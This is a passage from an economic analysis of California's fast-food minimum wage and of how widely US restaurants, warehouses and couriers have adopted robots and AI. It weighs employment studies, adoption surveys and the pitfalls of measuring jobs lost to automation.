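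The two-year results further weaken Dube's argument. By then, the QWI, which is less exposed to this distortion, shows the same 3.5 per cent fall as the QCEW in the revised paper by Clemens and colleagues. Dube's more positive QWI estimates stop at the end of 2024, only nine months after the rise took effect. His paper discusses the first version of theirs, and they discuss his results in their revision and in a further paper, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35931. Applying Dube's weighted comparison to a longer run of QWI data would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of states.

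If jobs fell by 3.5 per cent, the larger estimate, and pay per job rose by 8 per cent, fast-food workers as a group still earned about 4 per cent more in total. The Sling's *Was California’s 2024 Minimum Wage Increase for Fast-Food Workers Bad Economic Policy?* makes this case against the law's critics. People who would otherwise have had one of the lost jobs do not share in that gain.

Lower turnover also slightly reduces the incentive to automate, because it lowers the cost of hiring and training. Suppose a restaurant has 30 employees who work 25 hours a week, and replacing one of them costs $1,200, as in the earlier example. Dube's figures imply four to seven fewer departures a year, which would save $4,300 to $8,600. A 7 per cent pay rise to $20 would cost the same restaurant about $51,000 a year. The owner would still have more reason to buy a machine, because the savings from lower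 turnover offset only a small part of the higher wage bill.

### Phones that stay for four hours

Pandit (2025), in *Simply Can't Wait*, reports a much larger effect using a different kind of data, phone-location records from 2023 and 2024. He counted each visit of more than four hours as a shift, as Goolsbee and colleagues did when studying restaurant productivity. He compared limited-service restaurants with full-service restaurants and food and drink shops in the same Californian counties, leaving out places with their own minimum wage. On-site staffing fell by about 8 per cent. The decline began soon after the governor signed the law and had levelled off by the time the higher wage took effect.

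Pandit concludes that managers cut hours and put fewer people on each shift instead of dismissing workers. This could partly reconcile his figure with the job counts, since a worker who goes from five shifts a week to four still counts as one job in the QCEW. But his method can exaggerate a cut in hours. If a manager shortens a shift from five hours to three and a half, paid time falls by 30 per cent, but the whole shift disappears from his data. The records also include only a fraction of phones, and the typical restaurant has one or two tracked shifts a week.

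Pandit compares fast food with other businesses in California, which accounts for anything that affected the whole state, but not for anything that hurt fast food everywhere, such as customers tiring of higher menu prices. Comparing states, as Clemens and Dube do, accounts for changes across the industry but not for those specific to California. Pandit's best defence is that staffing did not fall at fast-food outlets in airports, hotels and grocery stores, which the law exempts. However, many of those outlets depend on travellers, so they may have avoided a slump that affected ordinary restaurants.

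Other studies of the law find less harm to employment. Pandit describes one by the economists Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy, which used early figures from the government's monthly payroll survey and found no harm. The government later revised those figures, and they now look more negative. Pandit also describes a study by Sovich and Hamdi of payroll records from about 5,000 large US employers. It found that hiring and turnover both fell, so the net effect on employment was modest, which agrees with Dube. The law covers only large employers, but their records contain little information about restaurants that closed or never opened.

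The Santa Cruz interviews, at more than 100 restaurants, were a more direct approach. Interviews can uncover what payroll records leave out, such as an owner's reasons for shortening shifts or buying a kiosk. But a manager who dislikes the law may blame it for a kiosk that the chain would have supplied anyway. The interviews also covered only California, so they cannot show what similar restaurants in other states were doing at the time.

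### A fall in jobs is not evidence of machines

None of these studies of California measures automation. Even if the law reduced fast-food employment by 3.5 per cent, the cause could have been higher prices, restaurant closures, machines or some mixture of these. Neither the QCEW nor the QWI records hours, so a cut in hours per job would not appear in their job counts. If hourly pay rose by 10 per cent while pay per job rose by 7 per cent, hours per job fell by about 3 per cent.

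Higher prices alone could account for the whole job loss. In *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that restaurant prices in four Californian metropolitan areas rose by 3.3 to 3.6 per cent relative to 17 areas elsewhere. If customers buy 1 per cent less food for each 1 per cent rise in price, restaurants would sell about 3.5 per cent fewer meals and, with the same equipment, need about 3.5 per cent fewer workers. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), also considers the price and job estimates a consistent account of what happened.

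The price rise is larger than wages alone would require. If labour makes up 30 per cent of a restaurant's costs, an 8 per cent pay rise adds only 2.4 per cent to those costs. Clemens and colleagues suggest that full-service restaurants also raised their prices, and that fast-food restaurants changed how they produce food and the quality of what they sell. Those changes could include new machines, but they could also be shorter menus or dirtier tables.

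Restaurant closures are harder to interpret. In the putty-clay model, job losses grow over several years as new restaurants that need fewer kitchen workers gradually replace those that close. Job losses in the QWI grew from 1.5 per cent after one year to 3.5 per cent after two, but they would also have grown if customers had changed their habits slowly. The employment data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't cover the new restaurants' equipment.

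The opposite inference fails as well, because restaurants could have installed machines even if Dube is right that employment hardly changed.

The most serious problem with comparing places is that large chains design their technology for the whole country. Suppose a chain cannot justify the cost of developing voice AI until California raises its minimum wage. It then installs the system in every state in the same year, and each restaurant cuts its staff by 3 per cent. A comparison of California with Texas would find no effect, although the Californian law caused all of the cuts. Every study that compares places, including the one of McDonald's kiosks, would miss an effect like this. The problem matters most for software, which costs so little to copy.

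There are few signs of a rush to buy kitchen robots, at least in California. Miso Robotics uses the $20 minimum wage in its advertising, but it had slightly fewer fry robots in use at the end of 2025 than around the time the law took effect.

### What data would settle it

Aaronson and Phelan note that no nationally representative data exist on how much US firms spend on automation. For fast food, researchers would need to know when each restaurant installed each machine, what share of orders or meals it handles, and how many hours the restaurant pays for each week. If they also had data on sales, prices and closures, they could work out how much of any fall in hours came from machines and how much from lost customers. Collecting these data need not be difficult, since the McDonald's survey covered touch screens by adding one question to its phone calls.

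Records of this kind would still not capture the effect of a nationwide rollout unless the chains also revealed how they decided on it. A dated list of the Taco Bell restaurants with voice AI would help, because comparing it with local wages and order volumes would show whether high-wage areas got it first.

The Californian law also allows a comparison that nobody seems to have used to study automation. A chain with 65 restaurants has to pay $20 an hour and one with 55 does not, though both serve the same customers and can buy the same kiosks. Neither is big enough to develop much technology of its own, so the problem of nationwide design would largely disappear. There may be too few chains of that size for a precise answer, but if those just above the threshold bought machines noticeably sooner than those just below it, that would be the first direct evidence that a higher minimum wage brings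 automation into fast food.

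## How widely have firms adopted the machines, and do they employ fewer people?

Few US firms use robots or AI for frontline tasks, although some of the largest employers use them heavily. Warehouses and courier firms employ many more people than they did in 2019, and restaurants slightly more. But rising employment can hide the effect of machines, because a growing firm may use them instead of hiring even more people.

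### AI in restaurants

According to the National Restaurant Association's *State of the Restaurant Industry 2026* (2026), 26 per cent of US restaurant operators use a tool that incorporates AI, but only 6 per cent use AI for customer orders. Marketing is the most common use, at 17 per cent. The 26 per cent therefore includes any restaurant that uses AI only to write advertisements, even if its crew's work has not changed.

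The association also asked about technology in general, including kiosks and apps. Among limited-service operators, 67 per cent said technology had significantly affected ordering and payment on the premises in the past two or three years, while 23 per cent said the same of food preparation. Technology has therefore affected ordering more than cooking across the industry, as well as at the few chains that get most of the publicity.

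Customers may be slowing the spread of AI ordering. In the association's consumer survey, 68 per cent of adults said they would order and pay at a kiosk. On a video screen, 62 per cent would order from a live person, but only 39 per cent would order from an AI persona. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but the 23-point gap suggests that a restaurant would meet less resistance to a remote cashier than to AI.

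### Why estimates of AI use differ

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In early May 2026, 19.8 per cent had (US Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Frontline industries were well behind, with fewer than 10 per cent of businesses using AI in accommodation and food services, and likewise in transportation, which includes warehouses and couriers (Garcia Luna, *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, 2026).

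The restaurant association's 26 per cent is more than twice the Census figure for food service. The Census category also includes hotels, but differences between the survey questions probably explain more of the gap. An operator may know that its scheduling software "incorporates AI" and still not think of the business as having used AI in the past two weeks. Non-response could also distort the Census results. About 117,000 businesses answered a longer set of AI questions between November 2025 and February 2026, only about 10 per cent of those asked, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

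Workers report more AI use than their employers do. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share of accommodation and food service workers who used generative AI for work at 30.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The share fell from 22.8 to 16.6 per cent in mid-2025 before nearly doubling, so the exact figure is not very reliable. It also counts uses that don't automate frontline tasks, such as a shift manager asking a chatbot to reword a notice about holidays. None of these surveys measures how many orders, boxes or trips machines handle.

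### Counting firms or counting workers

The share of firms that use a technology can be very different from the share of workers whose employer uses it. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of US firms but have 56.2 per cent of the jobs, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of firms but have about a quarter of the jobs. A survey that counts every firm equally therefore mostly describes small businesses.

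*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports Census figures showing that 18 per cent of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives produced a much higher employment-weighted figure of 78 per cent. Allen thinks that sampling and weighting explain a considerable share of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent. The Census figures suggest a smaller share, since weighting by employment adds only 14 of the 60 points. Differences in wording probably matter too, as does the pressure on executives to say that they use AI, which Allen also mentions.

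Weighting firms by their number of workers can exaggerate how widely frontline machines are used. In an invented example, 99 independent restaurants have 20 employees each and one chain has 10,000. Only the chain uses voice AI, so 1 per cent of firms have adopted it, but that firm employs 83 per cent of the workers. If the chain has installed it in a tenth of its restaurants, only about 8 per cent of all workers are in a restaurant that has it, and many of them cook or clean rather than take orders.

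Earlier Census data on automation have the same limitation. The Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* (2023) estimates that between 2016 and 2018, 52 per cent of manufacturing workers and 28 per cent of other workers worked at firms that used advanced technology to automate tasks. These are upper limits on the share of workers affected, because they include everyone at the firm, whatever their job.

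### Robots in use and robots sold

*The Robots Nobody Bought*, an essay on the Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey, reports that only 1.3 per cent of firms used robots, while 32 per cent used specialised software. The share with robots rose from 0.8 per cent of firms with one to four employees to 21.5 per cent of those with 25,000 or more. The figure for the largest firms comes from only a few hundred firms, but the increase with size is too steep to be due to sampling error.

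Seven in ten firms said robots were "not applicable" to their business. Some, such as law offices, have little for a robot to do. Among firms that thought robots were applicable, about one in five of the smallest used them, compared with four in five of the largest. According to the essay, the reason is the cost of fitting a robot to a particular site, which includes safety barriers and weeks of work by a specialist. A large firm can spread that cost over far more output, as the break-even rule predicts. But the survey doesn't distinguish firms whose work is too hard for a robot from those that have decided a robot would cost too much.

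An earlier round of the survey gives little reason to think robots were spreading quickly. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*, 1.8 per cent of companies reported low, moderate or high use in 2016–18. The later figure of 1.3 per cent does not necessarily mean that firms gave up their robots, since the survey's questions and methods may have changed. Both rounds are too old to include most of the machines in use in 2026.

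Manufacturers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots worldwide in 2025, 24 per cent more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 of them. Hospitality came second, but most hospitality robots guide visitors, give information or provide a video link, so their sales are a poor measure of automation in restaurant kitchens. The federation's *Service robots see global growth boom* put hospitality sales at just over 42,000 in 2024, down 11 per cent.

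Comparing totals from different years' reports can give the wrong trend because earlier totals can be revised, so the growth rate within each report is safer to use. The International Federation of Robotics (2024) counted nearly 113,000 transport and logistics robots sold in 2023. A year later it counted 102,900 for 2024 and called that a 14 per cent rise, which implies that it had cut its 2023 figure to about 90,000.

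Of the 205,000 professional service robots in the 2023 count, 162,284 went to buyers in the Asia-Pacific region and only 8,927 to buyers in the Americas. Sales may understate American use, because renting is now the main arrangement in the United States. Amazon also makes many of its own robots, which a count of sales could easily leave out.

### What adopters report about their staff

Most firms that adopt these technologies report no change in the number of people they employ. The Census Bureau (2025) asked firms how technology had affected their workforce between 2020 and 2022. Among those using robots, 9.5 per cent said robots had increased their number of workers and 8.1 per cent said robots had reduced it, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet 50.8 per cent had adopted robots to automate tasks that people had been doing. Many of them must have automated a task and kept as many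 employees as before, perhaps because the workers moved to other tasks or because the business was growing.

The answers about AI are similar. Garcia Luna reports that about 96 per cent of businesses using AI said it had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, with the rest evenly split between increases and decreases. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in the same survey, 10.1 per cent of AI-using businesses nationwide said AI had taken over a task from employees. That is about five times the share that said AI had reduced their employment.

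That ratio may change as firms use AI more. Bonney and colleagues find that firms are more likely to report job cuts if they use AI in more parts of the business and invest more in changing how they operate. The link may not be causal, because firms that are already reorganising may both cut jobs and buy software. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that deeper use will affect employment as little as the light use typical in early 2026.

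Six per cent of restaurant operators told the National Restaurant Association that investments in technology had permanently eliminated jobs. That figure counts operators rather than jobs, so one who eliminated a single post counts the same as one who eliminated a hundred. An owner who shortened shifts or stopped filling vacancies might have answered no. Fifty-five per cent of operators said they would cut staff if business conditions kept getting worse, so sales appear to influence their staffing far more than machines do.

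### Employment since 2019

Jobs at US restaurants and bars fell from 12.2 million at the end of 2019 to 9.7 million during the pandemic, then rose to 12.5 million by the end of 2025, according to the association's figures, which are based on Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The association expected full-service restaurants to end 2026 still more than 100,000 jobs below their pre-pandemic level, so all the growth since 2019 came from other businesses, such as fast-food restaurants and coffee shops.

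Jobs thus grew more in the part of the industry where operators most often report that technology has changed ordering. This does not show that the technology added jobs, because customers' habits changed at the same time. Takeaway, drive-through and delivery rose from 74.1 per cent of limited-service customer traffic in 2019 to 89.9 per cent in 2025, and delivery alone rose from 5.0 to 12.4 per cent. Goolsbee and colleagues found that this shift is linked to much higher sales per worker, even without new machines in the kitchen.

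The National Restaurant Association forecast 12.6 million restaurant and bar jobs by the end of 2026. The government's November count, only 55,000 above February 2020, suggests that hiring fell short. Weak demand is enough to explain this, because restaurants with fewer customers need fewer staff whether or not they have a kiosk. The association's *Restaurants remain resilient despite challenging business conditions* (2026) cut its forecast for inflation-adjusted sales growth in 2026 from 1.3 to 0.8 per cent. In February, the National Restaurant Association (2026) had already reported that 60 per cent of operators saw weaker customer traffic over the previous year.

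In warehousing and delivery, by contrast, employment grew. By the second half of 2026, warehouses employed over a third more people than in 2019, and courier firms over a quarter more. Growth in online shopping explains much of this. Its share of US retail sales rose from about 11 per cent at the end of 2019 to about 16 per cent in the spring of 2020, when many shops were closed. The share then fell slightly, but was back to about 16 per cent by 2025.

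Most of the growth in warehouse jobs came by 2022, and the total has changed much less since. Firms may have hired too many people during the boom and then had no need to hire more, or robots may have let them handle more goods with the same staff, as Amazon plans to do on a large scale. Either would leave payroll figures flat, and both are probably true to some extent. In delivery, the job cuts at UPS are also hard to interpret because they combine automation with a decision to carry fewer parcels.

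### How avoided hiring hides in the figures

Employment depends on how much a business produces and how much each worker produces:

number of workers = output ÷ output per worker

In an invented example, a warehouse has 100 workers and ships 10,000 items a day. It installs robots, and orders then rise by 30 per cent.

| | Items a day | Items per worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
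| Orders rise by 30%, output per worker rises by 30% | 13,000 | 130 | 100 |
| Orders rise by 30%, output per worker stays the same | 13,000 | 100 | 130 |
| Orders then fall by 10% at the automated warehouse | 11,700 | 130 | 90 |

In the second row, headcount is flat, but the third row shows that the warehouse would otherwise have needed 30 more people. In the last row, ten jobs disappear after the robots arrive, but the cause is the fall in orders.

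Even 30 avoided hires could be too high an estimate, because robots may not have caused the whole rise in output per worker. Managers might also have raised targets or closed a slow part of the building. If those changes alone would have raised output per worker by 18 per cent, the warehouse would have needed 110 people without robots, so the robots avoided only ten hires.

Researchers who don't adjust for inflation could also mistake higher menu prices for productivity gains from machines. The association expected restaurant and food service sales to rise by 4.3 per cent in 2026, mostly because of higher menu prices. It expected jobs to rise by roughly 0.6 per cent, from 15.7 to 15.8 million, a total that includes canteens and other catering. Sales per worker would then rise by almost 4 per cent in dollars, but by only about 0.2 per cent after inflation.

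The association expects the industry to have 17.3 million jobs in 2036, about 9.5 per cent more than ten years earlier, or growth of just under 1 per cent a year. If inflation-adjusted sales kept growing by only 0.8 per cent a year, sales per worker would fall slightly, so the projection requires either faster sales growth or almost no gain in productivity. It therefore implies little displacement of workers. But a trade association has reason to present its industry as a growing employer, so its projection is weaker evidence than a statistical agency's would be.

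### Why adopters can grow while their rivals shrink

Firms that automate often end up with more employees. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that French and Spanish firms that adopted robots expanded at their competitors' expense. Robots lower a firm's costs, so it can cut prices and take customers from firms without robots.

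Suppose that two parcel depots each have 100 workers and handle 1,000 parcels an hour. One installs machines that cut the labour needed per parcel by 20 per cent. It lowers its prices and grows to 1,400 parcels an hour, for which it needs 112 workers. The other depot falls to 600 parcels an hour and needs 60 workers. Total employment has fallen by 14 per cent, from 200 to 172, but a researcher who compared the two depots would conclude that machines create jobs, because the depot that installed them gained 12 workers while its rival lost 40.

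Total employment does not have to fall, because both depots could grow if lower prices brought in enough new parcels. To find out whether it falls, a researcher has to follow the whole market, including firms that close.

Adopters also differ from other firms before they buy anything. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) used a Census survey of more than 300,000 US firms that covered AI, robots, specialised equipment, specialised software and cloud computing. ITIF's *Adoption of Advanced Technologies Associated With Higher Labor Productivity in 2016–2018* (2022) reports that firms using at least one of these had 11.4 per cent higher labour productivity than firms using none, after accounting for differences such as industry. Some of that gap may exist because well-run firms are more likely to buy new technology. The figure also cannot be used to estimate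 the effect of robots, because a firm that only moved its files to the cloud counts as an adopter.

### Why factory results do not carry over

The most cited estimate of job losses from robots comes from a 2020 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo. As Schaal summarises it, one more robot per thousand workers reduces the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. If 60 per cent of adults work, that is about three jobs lost per robot.

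Acemoglu and Restrepo did not observe which firms in each area bought robots. They estimated each area's exposure from the industries it had specialised in before the robots arrived:

change in exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × change in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

For example, if a fifth of a town's workers make cars and the car industry adds ten robots per thousand workers, while other industries add none, the town's exposure rises by two robots per thousand workers. The study compared changes in employment in more and less exposed areas. To avoid confusing the effect of robots with that of a local boom or slump, it predicted US exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe.

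This method mostly measures what happened in places that make cars. Altindag and colleagues, who used it to study claims for disability benefits, note that carmakers installed 81 per cent of new US industrial robots between 2004 and 2016. For the early part of that period, they reproduced the job losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo had found, but the effect later turned positive, and over the whole period employment did not fall in the more exposed areas. They also cite research in Germany which found that new jobs in business services made up for those lost in factories.

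Applying the figure of three jobs lost per robot to delivery would greatly overstate the losses. Starship's average pavement robot makes no more deliveries in a day than a courier can make in an hour, so it replaces a small fraction of one job. A kiosk does not count as an industrial robot, but it can save several hours of a cashier's work a day because customers do that work themselves.

Restaurants also compete more locally than car plants do. A car plant sells across the country, so when it automates and grows, the plants that lose sales may be hundreds of miles away. A burger restaurant mostly takes customers from others nearby, so a local study would be more likely to include both the restaurants that gain customers and those that lose them. That would make it a better test of the total effect on jobs than a comparison of individual firms.

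Japanese care homes are a closer comparison for frontline services than car plants. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) used regional differences in robot subsidies to separate the effect of robots on nursing home staffing from that of good management. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. Care homes in an ageing country have far more demand than they can staff, so a restaurant with too few customers might respond very differently. South Korea has also subsidised ordering kiosks and serving robots for small businesses, and researchers could use the same approach there to compare paid hours at similar restaurants that did and did not receive the money.
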